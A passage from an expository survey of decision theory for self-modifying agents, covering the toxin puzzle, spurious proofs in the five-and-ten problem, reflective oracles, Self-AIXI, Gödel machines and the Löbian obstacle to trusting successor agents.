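They also argue from results. They write that it would be strange if the correct theory were not the one that produces the most utility, and people had to hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones. Parfit could accept that people might have good reason to hide the books, but he would say this has no bearing on whether their contents are true.

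Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids the problem in one of Parfit's examples. The robber reacts to the drug, not to anything the man will decide, so an FDT agent would see no benefit in burning manuscripts. But it would refuse to hand over the coconut, for the same reason that it refuses to pay a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived.

Another way to avoid Kagan's argument is to start from something other than benefit. The philosopher Stephen Darwall sketches a Kantian theory in which the principles of rational conduct are those that would guide an ideally self-determining rational being. Darwall also finds Kantian ideas in Gauthier's work, but he sees them as in tension with the rest of it. The reasoning that first leads Gauthier to utility maximization threatens to undermine his attack on it.

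### The toxin puzzle

So far the agents have managed to acquire their dispositions, some of them with drugs. Can an agent acquire one just by deciding to? Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether they have the intention, and if they do, the money will be in the bank hours before they are due to drink. They don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

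A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, but the person can see that by tomorrow afternoon there will be no reason to drink. Planning to form the intention and then change one's mind after midnight doesn't work, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a killer to enforce the intention. Kavka concludes that the person will find it extremely hard, if not impossible, to win the money. He says our reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

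Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. Suppose one could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that would release the toxin into one's mouth in the morning, and the billionaire accepted this as proof. A million dollars would be worth the unpleasant night, but deciding to drink and then drinking gets the same money without the straps. An objector can agree that this would be less unpleasant and still hold that drinking is irrational when the time comes. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, argues along these lines that the rationality of the intention doesn't transfer to the act.

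Philosophers also disagree about what prevents someone from intending to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) discusses several proposals. One is that only reasons for an act can lead someone to intend it. But people sometimes settle a question early just to get it off their minds, which is a benefit of deciding and not of the act. Kavka proposed that nobody can intend an act they expect to have no good reason to do.

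The philosopher Alfred Mele's counterexample to this is Ted, who is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can only affect whether he drinks it intentionally, and he keeps his intentions unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. He can intend to drink and collect the million, even though he will have no good reason to drink the next day. Mele infers that everyone else can't form this intention because they believe they won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller traces the difficulty further back, to their belief that they will have no motive that could explain drinking. A motive in this sense explains an action but need not justify it.

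If either of them is right, an agent can intend an act that it regards as unjustified, as long as it can expect to do it anyway. This favors Parfit, because believing that an act will be rational is then not the only way to become disposed to do it. Ordinary people lack Ted's curse, but an agent that can rewrite itself could install something similar. (The billionaire might well object that this was as much of a trick as hypnosis.)

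### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman takes a position between Parfit's and Gauthier's. People have limited time and information, so they settle on rough plans and fill in the details later. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* summarizes his view, a plan governs what the person does from then on, and they need a special reason to give it up. An earlier decision can therefore affect what it is rational to do now.

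In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stresses that people often follow a plan out of habit, without asking whether to reconsider it, and that this can be rational when the habit is useful. But he wants to avoid "rule-worship", or sticking to a generally useful rule when it is plainly better to break it, so he proposes two further conditions, which Rudy-Hiller describes. An agent that forms an intention by deliberating must expect that carrying it out will be rational, and if it sticks to the intention, it must not later regret having done so.

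These conditions can be tried on an example from *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007), in which a modern Ulysses is walking home from the office to dinner with Penelope. He knows that he will want to join his friends once he passes their favorite bar, the Sirens. If he walks on, he will presumably be glad of it the next morning, so by Bratman's test he can rationally keep to his plan. Someone who drinks the toxin will spend the next day ill and wish they hadn't, so drinking is irrational, and a person who foresees this can't rationally intend it. The farmer would presumably regret returning the help as well, so the test doesn't give Gauthier the result he wanted, that returning it is rational. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, places Bratman between resolute and sophisticated choosers.

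Verbeek argues instead that Ulysses decides early to avoid a last-minute mistake, because he has reason to distrust the judgment he will have outside the bar. An 11-year-old boy who can't stand girls, but expects to like them in a few years, has no such reason and shouldn't vow to avoid them forever. Verbeek's argument doesn't seem to apply to the toxin either, because the drinker's judgment will be no worse in the afternoon than it was the night before.

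McClennen defends resolute choice and, like Gauthier, rejects the usual view that a rational person can't win the million. Someone who drinks the toxin and has the million is better off than someone who never got the money, so both the earlier and later selves gain from resolve. *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* challenges both this kind of defense and the kind that judges an act by the plan it belongs to. If the standard of rationality is the agent's preferences at the time of choice, acting against them is irrational whatever the earlier self wanted. If the standard is something else, such as the agent's lasting interests, resisting temptation may already be the best act by that standard, and appealing to plans or cooperation between selves adds nothing.

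### What hangs on it?

Parfit points out that the self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory agree about which dispositions to acquire and differ only over whether the resulting acts are rational. The post that reframes LessWrong's decision theories as commitment theory similarly claims to change the terminology but not the practical recommendations. If an agent changes itself with a drug or irrevocably rewrites its code, whether we call its later acts rational makes no difference to what it does.

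The answer can matter to an agent that has only its own resolve to rely on. Gauthier argued that people who consider retaliation irrational can't intend to retaliate, and so lose the protection that the intention would give them. Parfit grants that something like this may often be true, but he doubts that people could easily come to believe Gauthier's theory solely because believing it would benefit them, since they might need hypnosis to do so.

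The label also matters if the agent can change back. According to the self-interest theory, the farmer should stop being trustworthy as soon as his crops are in. If he accepts the theory, his neighbor will expect him to do this, so he needs a way to make his trustworthiness permanent. With the earlier payoffs, this is worth at most 8 − 5 = 3 to him, and if it requires him to give up more, both of them harvest alone. A farmer who believes Gauthier, and whose neighbor knows it, only needs to give his word.

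## Predicting one's own choice while making it

The person in the toxin puzzle can't intend to drink the toxin because they can foresee that they won't drink it the next afternoon. This kind of foresight can also interfere with ordinary choices. To evaluate a change to itself, an agent has to predict how it will act afterward and compare changing with staying the same, even though it may already know which it will do.

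### Acts the agent will not take

Suppose a deterministic program has worked out from its own code that it will leave itself unchanged. Under EDT, the value of changing depends on probabilities of the form

P(*w* | change) = P(*w* and change) / P(change) = 0/0

which are undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, note that standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid. An ideal reasoner assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so if it knows its own code, it knows its own act.

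A little uncertainty makes the fraction defined, but the answer can still be bad. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent will take the best available act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the best act is worth 10, the usual act is worth 5, and an agent with damaged circuits will go on to lose 20 through other mistakes. The agent then expects 10 − 20 = −10 if it takes the best act, so it takes the usual one. But the damage would be only the most likely explanation for taking the best act, not a result of it.

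A CDT agent avoids this mistake. It sets its act directly, ignoring the act's usual causes, and compares 10 with 5. To do this it needs a model that represents its act as a single item, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has specified how to construct one. A program's act is produced by many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines. A model that leaves out the transistors may miss that one option takes so much computation that the hardware might overheat.

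### Löb's theorem

Agents that reason by formal proof face a stranger difficulty, which comes from the theorem that lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate. Let □P mean that some formal system has a proof of P. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove that P is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, even a trustworthy formal system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" only for the statements P that it can already prove. This makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same system.

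The proof of the theorem relies on three conditions, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic course, sets out:

- If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- It proves that if A → B and A both have proofs, then B has one.
- It proves that if A has a proof, then □A has one too.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true", and methods that go back to Kurt Gödel guarantee that there is such a sentence. Now suppose that the system proves □P → P. The argument has five steps, all of which the system can carry out:

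1. If L has a proof, then □L has one too. Since L amounts to □L → P, combining the two proofs gives a proof of P. So □L → □P.
2. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is just what L amounts to, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since it has proved L, it can prove □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give P.

The argument holds whatever P is about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015) explains that researchers on self-modifying agents often cite the theorem because it captures the circularity that arises when a program reasons about a world that includes its own output. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the theorem also matters for real computers.

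### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant describe, it has its own source code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent follows this program:

- Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes $10 it gets *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
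- On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

The true amounts are $5 and $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, so the second half of P is true as well.
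4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses nothing except the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it and prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

P is true of an agent that never takes the $10, so the agent hasn't proved anything false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because a longer search is more certain to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

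The same thing could happen if the agent were choosing between keeping its present code and installing a better successor. It might prove that the successor would achieve nothing, and therefore keep its code. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids this problem because their model gives it an expectation about what follows every action, including those it never takes.

People don't seem to get stuck in this way. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think she would have to be blind to do it. Her absurd idea does no harm because it is about the worse option, while the formal agent's is about the better one.

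### What the repairs cost

The program above is lopsided because it takes $5 if it finds a suitable proof and $10 by default. The agent could instead search short proofs first and act on the first one that ranks either option above the other. In this simple world, it would then take the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If a complicated program produced the same payouts, the shortest proof would bypass the complications and be spurious. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* makes a similar point about acting on the first proof found.

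Uncertainty about the situation isn't enough to solve the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does.

A more effective repair is the "chicken rule", which comes up in a LessWrong discussion, *question issue with the 5 10 problem*. An agent following this rule takes the $10 if it proves that it will take the $5. If its proof system proves only truths, it can therefore never prove that it will take the $5, which rules out any proof that depends on this. But the agent then has to remain ignorant of its own choice. If its proof system is unsound and the rule is triggered, the agent does something because it proved that it wouldn't, however bad the act is.

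Another option is to keep the agent's source code out of the proof system. The system then can't prove that a proof of P would lead the agent to take the $5, so step 4 fails. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* remarks that this restores a clean separation between the agent's decision process and everything else. An agent with that separation would have trouble recognizing that a predictor or a copy was running the same code, which it needs to know in Newcomb's problem.

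Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that keeps the source code and changes the order of the search. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its options and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and checks whether taking the $5 bill provably yields $10. It could prove this spuriously from a proof that it won't take the $5, but it would then take the $5 and make that proof's conclusion false, so a sound proof system contains no such proof. The agent moves on to the $10 bill, proves that taking it yields $10, and takes it. Benson-Tilsen (2014) showed that an agent of this kind always picks the best option whose outcome it can prove.

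This method has several costs:

- No ordinary program can carry it out, because it has to know when a proof doesn't exist, and a search that has found nothing so far can't settle that.
- It considers only outcomes that the agent can prove, so it doesn't work if outcomes are random. It may also fail if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.
- It works when the agent evaluates its own options but can fail for other programs. Suppose a program always picks Low, which pays 1, when Medium would pay 2 and High would pay 3. Since the program provably never picks Medium, "if it picks Medium, it gets 3" has a proof, and the method may name Medium as its best option.

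The method can also turn skill at prediction into a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev (2011), a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, predicts the 9 and writes 1.

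Agents that learn from experience can avoid spurious beliefs by exploring, or occasionally taking each option at random. After enough rounds, such an agent will have learned that the $10 bill pays $10. Picking the $5 bill one time in a hundred to keep its information up to date costs it 5 cents per round on average. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others.

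What an agent learns from a random act may not hold when it does the same thing regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who won't steal. A rare, random theft might be impossible to predict and not worth punishing, so the agent would have evidence from experience that stealing benefits it. But if it had a policy of stealing, it wouldn't get the job. An agent that tried a new disposition for an afternoon could be misled in the same way, because others respond to its usual disposition.

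### Choices that undermine themselves

So far, a forecast has made an act look bad and so helped to come true. In Death in Damascus, a forecast makes an act look bad and so helps to prove itself wrong. Suppose that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time which city the man will visit. If the man thinks he will go to Damascus with probability *q*, he should think Death is there with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Under CDT, his chances of survival are then:

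| Chance that he goes to Damascus | Chance that Death is there | Survival if he goes to Damascus | Survival if he goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 18% |

The more confident he is of going to one city, the better the other looks. Meacham calls a decision unstable if, whichever available act we assume the agent does, some other act has a higher expected value. EDT doesn't produce this kind of instability, because an EDT agent comparing the cities this way would have to calculate the expected value of going to Aleppo given that it goes to Damascus, which is another case of 0/0.

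Gibbard and Harper, who published the case, thought the instability was a real feature of the man's situation, not a flaw in CDT. Meacham agrees that it does little harm here, because the man still goes to one city or the other. But the philosopher Reed Richter (1986) devised a version in which the instability affects what the man does. He starts in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. He is hungry, thirsty and tired. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city.

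After a few steps toward Aleppo, the man becomes more confident that he is going there, and therefore that Death is there too. He turns back toward Damascus until the same thing happens. He keeps changing direction for about four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have predicted all of this at the start. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there, which wouldn't help him escape Death but would save him four hours in the desert.

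One might object that he shouldn't become more confident of reaching Aleppo if he knows he will turn around. But if his confidence stayed the same, he would have no reason to turn around, and he would reach Aleppo after all. Meacham avoids the puzzle by adding that each step might be followed by involuntary steps in random directions. A step toward Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there, whatever he plans.

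Richter and the philosopher Paul Weirich use cases like these to raise a different objection to CDT. They argue that it should generally be rational to know what one is going to do before doing it. A man who follows CDT can't know where he will go, since knowing it would give him a reason to go elsewhere.

### Ratifiable options and resting points

An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected value once the agent assumes it will choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable under CDT. As the agent grows more confident that it will take both boxes, it thinks the million is less likely to be there, but two-boxing remains $1,000 better than one-boxing. Neither city is ratifiable for the man avoiding Death.

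Some philosophers have suggested that agents should choose only ratifiable options, but this rule gives no advice when no option is ratifiable. Another approach is to treat deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps adjusting its probability of doing each act until the acts it might still choose look equally good. The man stops changing his mind when he is 50% likely to go to each city. CDT then gives him an even chance of survival in either city, but if Death can predict how his deliberation turns out, Death will still be waiting for him nine times out of ten. He has an even chance only if the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

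Neal applies this approach to Newcomb insurance, a variant of Newcomb's problem that Ahmed devised. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing one box or two, but before opening them, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. In total, the agent gets:

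| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. A CDT agent that chooses a whole plan will never bet "right", because it would get $50 more by taking the other number of boxes and betting "wrong", whatever the forecast was. But once it has chosen its boxes, it thinks the forecast has a 0.8 probability of being right. Betting "right" is then worth (0.8 × 25) − (0.2 × 75) = $5, and betting "wrong" is worth −$5, so it bets "right". Before choosing its boxes, it would therefore pay up to $50 to bind its later self to bet "wrong". The gain is only apparent, because agents that take one box average $85 if they bet "right" and $75 if they bet "wrong", even before paying for the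 binding.

If the agent does plan to bet "wrong", its choice of boxes becomes unstable. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast was one-boxing. Taking one box is worth $75, and taking two is worth 175*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 25. As the agent leans further toward two boxes, *p* falls toward 0.2 and the value of taking two falls toward $15, so one box looks better. As it leans further toward one box, *p* rises toward 0.8 and the value of taking two rises toward $135, so two boxes look better.

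To show how such an agent could reach a decision, Neal imagines a display showing 1 or 2 and a button that switches between them. The agent's choice is whichever number is showing when a hidden timer runs out. The agent presses the button whenever the other number looks better. With each press it becomes less confident of the choice it has just abandoned, so it soon presses again. In effect, it chooses at random without having decided to. Its probabilities stay near the resting point, where *p* is 0.5 and it is equally likely to end up with one box or two. If the transparent box held $40, the resting point would move to *p* = 0.3, and the agent would end up with one box only one time in six.

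Neal concludes that no ordinary predictor could be 80% accurate about such an agent. The outcome depends on exactly when the timer stops and when the agent presses the button, and a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change the timing. The standard Newcomb problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because the case for taking two boxes doesn't weaken as the agent comes to accept it.

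An agent that foresees its own later bet has a different problem. It knows that it will bet "right", so one box is worth 200*p* − 75 and two boxes are worth $25. These are again equal when *p* is 0.5, but this balance is unstable. If *p* is slightly higher, one box looks better, so the agent leans toward one box and *p* rises further. If *p* is slightly lower, the agent ends up taking two boxes. The agent therefore averages $85 or gets $25, depending on its first guess about the forecast.

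Neal also considers a predictor that simulates the agent in such detail that the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Taking one box and betting "right" is then the only ratifiable plan. It is worth nearly $125 if the simulation is almost perfect, and EDT recommends it too. But Neal doubts that a simulation could be so accurate, because wavering between two options could magnify even a tiny error.

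### Oracles that toss a coin

A machine that told the man in the desert where he was going would not help him, because he would then go somewhere else. The same problem arises for a program that checks whether it is more likely than not to print A, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either answer leads the program to print the letter that makes the answer wrong. Programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code have a different problem. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes.

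Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, deal with both problems. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Usually an oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can answer both. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define it by how it answers questions of the form "does this program, given this input, print A with a probability above *p*?" If the true probability is *q*, the oracle answers

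- yes, if *q* is greater than *p*
- no, if *q* is less than *p*
- yes or no at random, if *q* equals *p*

For the contrary program, *p* is ½. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints A half the time, so *q* is also ½ and the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way. If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the probability of that to the possible outputs.

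A program can use the oracle to estimate how likely any program, including itself, is to do a particular thing. It checks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. It never has to run the program it is predicting, so it doesn't get caught in an endless loop.

No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that get as close as one likes to the oracle's behavior, although it can never determine how close they are. Demski and Garrabrant also point out the limitation that agents built on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs.

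### An agent that forecasts itself

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The design, Self-AIXI, dates from 2023 and is a variant of Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and plans the best response to all of them together. AIXI isn't computable, so it can't appear in any of the environments it considers.

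Self-AIXI doesn't plan. It has a model of its environment and a model of itself, and learns about both from what has happened so far. It values each possible next act by the reward it expects if

- it does that act now
- the environment responds as the environment model predicts
- its own later acts are those that the self-model predicts

Self-AIXI values each act by what its later policy will do, then takes the act with the highest value. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also values acts this way, but it knows its later policy. Self-AIXI has to infer that policy from its own behavior, much as people make plans without being able to fully predict what they will do later.

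The original work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's actual policy was in the set of policies its self-model covers, but didn't construct such a set. One is hard to find because the agent's policy depends on its self-model, which has to cover that policy. Wyeth and colleagues use the set of all policies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. This set includes every computable policy, and they prove that it also includes a policy for Self-AIXI. The self-model gives some weight to every policy in the set, so it never rules out an act completely, and the agent doesn't have to divide zero by zero.

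A defined value can still be a poor one, as the example of the agent with the cosmic rays shows. Self-AIXI updates its self-model on the act it is considering, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as evidential reasoning. So if it considers an act that only a badly behaved agent would take, it may expect to behave badly afterward. The 2023 work suggests that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but the argument depends on it behaving reasonably even after acts it would not normally take. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any set of policies and environments.

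When several agents reason about each other in this way, they must also all use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people who have never met. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that predicts only itself, since that agent can use one oracle to model both its behavior and its surroundings.

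## Trusting the successor

Self-AIXI predicts its later acts from what it has done so far. This is little help to an agent about to replace itself with a better reasoner, because the successor will do things the present agent would never have thought of. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program could play those moves itself. So the agent needs grounds for trusting its successor that don't depend on checking each choice in advance.

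Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust its later self to use its intelligence for the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. People do this when they plan a drive to a new city but not the steps they will take there. Standard decision theory can't represent such trust, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such an agent can't know that its successor will choose the best act without also knowing which act that is. Theorem 16 on realistic agents relies on a similar idealization.

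### The Gödel machine

One way to be sure of a successor is to require a proof before switching to it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs. One deals with the environment by some ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs (including computing time), and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

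The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Before it runs a candidate rewrite, it must prove a "target theorem":

utility of switching to the candidate at time *t* > utility of continuing with the present code

The time *t* lies slightly in the future, because the machine needs a moment to check the proof and hand over control.

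Schmidhuber argues that a machine can accept the first improvement it can prove without passing up a better one it could expect to find. The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing with the present code, which includes continuing to search. Suppose a candidate would bring the machine's utility to 110, but the machine can expect 130 if it keeps looking. The target theorem is then false, even if the machine's current way of acting yields only 100. If further searching would take so much time that the machine could expect only 105, the theorem is true, and the machine will switch if it finds a proof. In this sense, every rewrite it makes is globally optimal.

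This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. Consistent axioms can still prove falsehoods, and one could be that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

The machine also has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies similar limits on checking how a proposed modification relates to the agent that would adopt it. Schmidhuber responds to the objection from Rice's theorem that a real machine faces a limited number of specific cases, and that humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either.

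Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the brief effort of making the change. The machine wouldn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good. The argument that they will be good relies on two premises: the searcher makes a rewrite only after proving that it helps, and whatever it proves is true. The difficulty is in justifying the second premise.

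### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) isolated the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves a successor of the same design, which approves another, and so on. Suppose Agent 1 has a goal G and takes an action only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action achieves G. It is deciding whether to build Agent 2, a faster agent that follows the same rule and also uses S. As before, □ means "S has a proof that".

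1. Building Agent 2 is itself an act, so Agent 1 must first prove that it achieves G.
2. Agent 1 knows Agent 2's code. For every act *b*, it can therefore prove that if Agent 2 does *b*, then □(*b* achieves G).
3. Agent 1 can't tell which act Agent 2 will choose. To conclude that G will come about, it needs "if □(*b* achieves G), then *b* achieves G" for every *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement about a particular *b* only if it already proves that *b* achieves G.
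5. So S can prove the statement for every *b* only if it proves that every act achieves G, in which case Agent 1 has no need of a successor.

Agent 1 therefore can't approve Agent 2, even though the two reason in exactly the same way. The problem remains if the second machine only reasons and doesn't act. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines an assistant that searches for proofs in S and reports that it has found one. The first agent knows that the assistant made no mistakes, but it can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

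### A chain that runs down

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let S0 be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. S1 is S0 plus the assumption that whatever S0 proves is true. S2 adds the same assumption about S1, and S3 adds it about S2.

| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 | S2 |
| 2 | S2 | S1 |
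| 3 | S1 | S0 |
| 4 | S0 | nothing as strong as S0 |

Each agent may be faster than the one before, but it can prove less. For example, S3 proves that S2 is free of contradictions, which S2 can't prove about itself. A designer could start the chain with many more levels, but an agent that replaced itself every second would use up a million of them in under 12 days.

### Two chains that keep their strength

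Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent falls below a fixed strength. One uses ZFC, the usual axioms for modern mathematics, and numbers all possible proofs in it. The system T*n* consists of Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that if none of the first *n* proofs ends in a contradiction, then whatever T(*n* + 1) proves is true. T*n* can check the first *n* proofs by computation, so it can prove that the next system is trustworthy. The next system can do the same for the one after it. If ZFC is consistent, so are all the systems in the chain.

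The drawback is that every system in the chain proves, by another use of Löb's theorem, that ZFC contains a contradiction somewhere beyond the proofs already checked. Almost all mathematicians think this is false.

Such a chain can also lead to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent is in charge for one day, and the goal is that somebody presses a button on any day. An agent may leave the button alone if it can prove that somebody will press it later. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that somebody will press it later. Today's agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. In the chain that runs down, Agent 4 has no successor it can rely on, so it presses the button itself.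 Demski and Garrabrant say that a good account of self-trust has to avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number, zero or greater. It also has a limited form of self-trust: if it proves something about κ, and κ is above zero, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. The goal is for the world to stay safe for at least κ steps. Suppose the successor acts only on proofs that the world will stay safe for κ steps after it takes over. If κ is above zero, Agent 1 can conclude that the world will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover itself is one more safe step, bringing the total to κ. If κ is zero, the goal requires no safe steps, so it is already met.

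According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that these agents think they might become inconsistent after step κ but don't mind, because they don't care about the world after that. The method also requires a goal that is trivially achieved over zero steps, so it works for staying safe but not for getting a button pressed.

### Doing no worse than oneself

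The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a simpler workaround. A program plays a game that it can lose by making a bad move or by accepting a replacement that later loses. Program X accepts a replacement Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts an exact copy of itself, since a program can't lose in fewer steps than itself.

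Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic can see that X will never lose. X's design prevents it from losing in one step, so no replacement it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, which means its replacements can't either, and so on for any number of steps.

If X instead accepted only programs that provably never lose, it couldn't prove that it qualified. To do so, it would have to prove that programs with such a proof really never lose, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) begins with this failure and slightly changes the rule to restore the program's trust in itself.

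Comparing a successor with the present agent avoids the need for an absolute guarantee, but the result is only as good as the present agent. If X had a flaw that would make it lose on step 100, it could accept a replacement with the same flaw.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps the proofs but changes what the agent concludes from them. A statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's systems can infer from any statement A that A is assertible, but they have no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". With this weaker notion, a system can prove that everything it proves is assertible.

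Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if A would permit the agent to do something, "A is assertible" permits it too. The agent can now act on its assistant's report without reading the proof. It can also act if it knows that a proof exists but is too long to write out.

In exchange, the agent gives up the general rule that whatever is assertible is true, which would lead to a contradiction. It also gives up the principle that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because that would force it to accept a contradiction as assertible. But Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough, because some consistent but false axioms let the system prove that "0 = 1" is assertible.

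A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the agent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act and using it only to prove theorems. Similarly, an agent that rewrites itself could be allowed to change only certain parts of its code.

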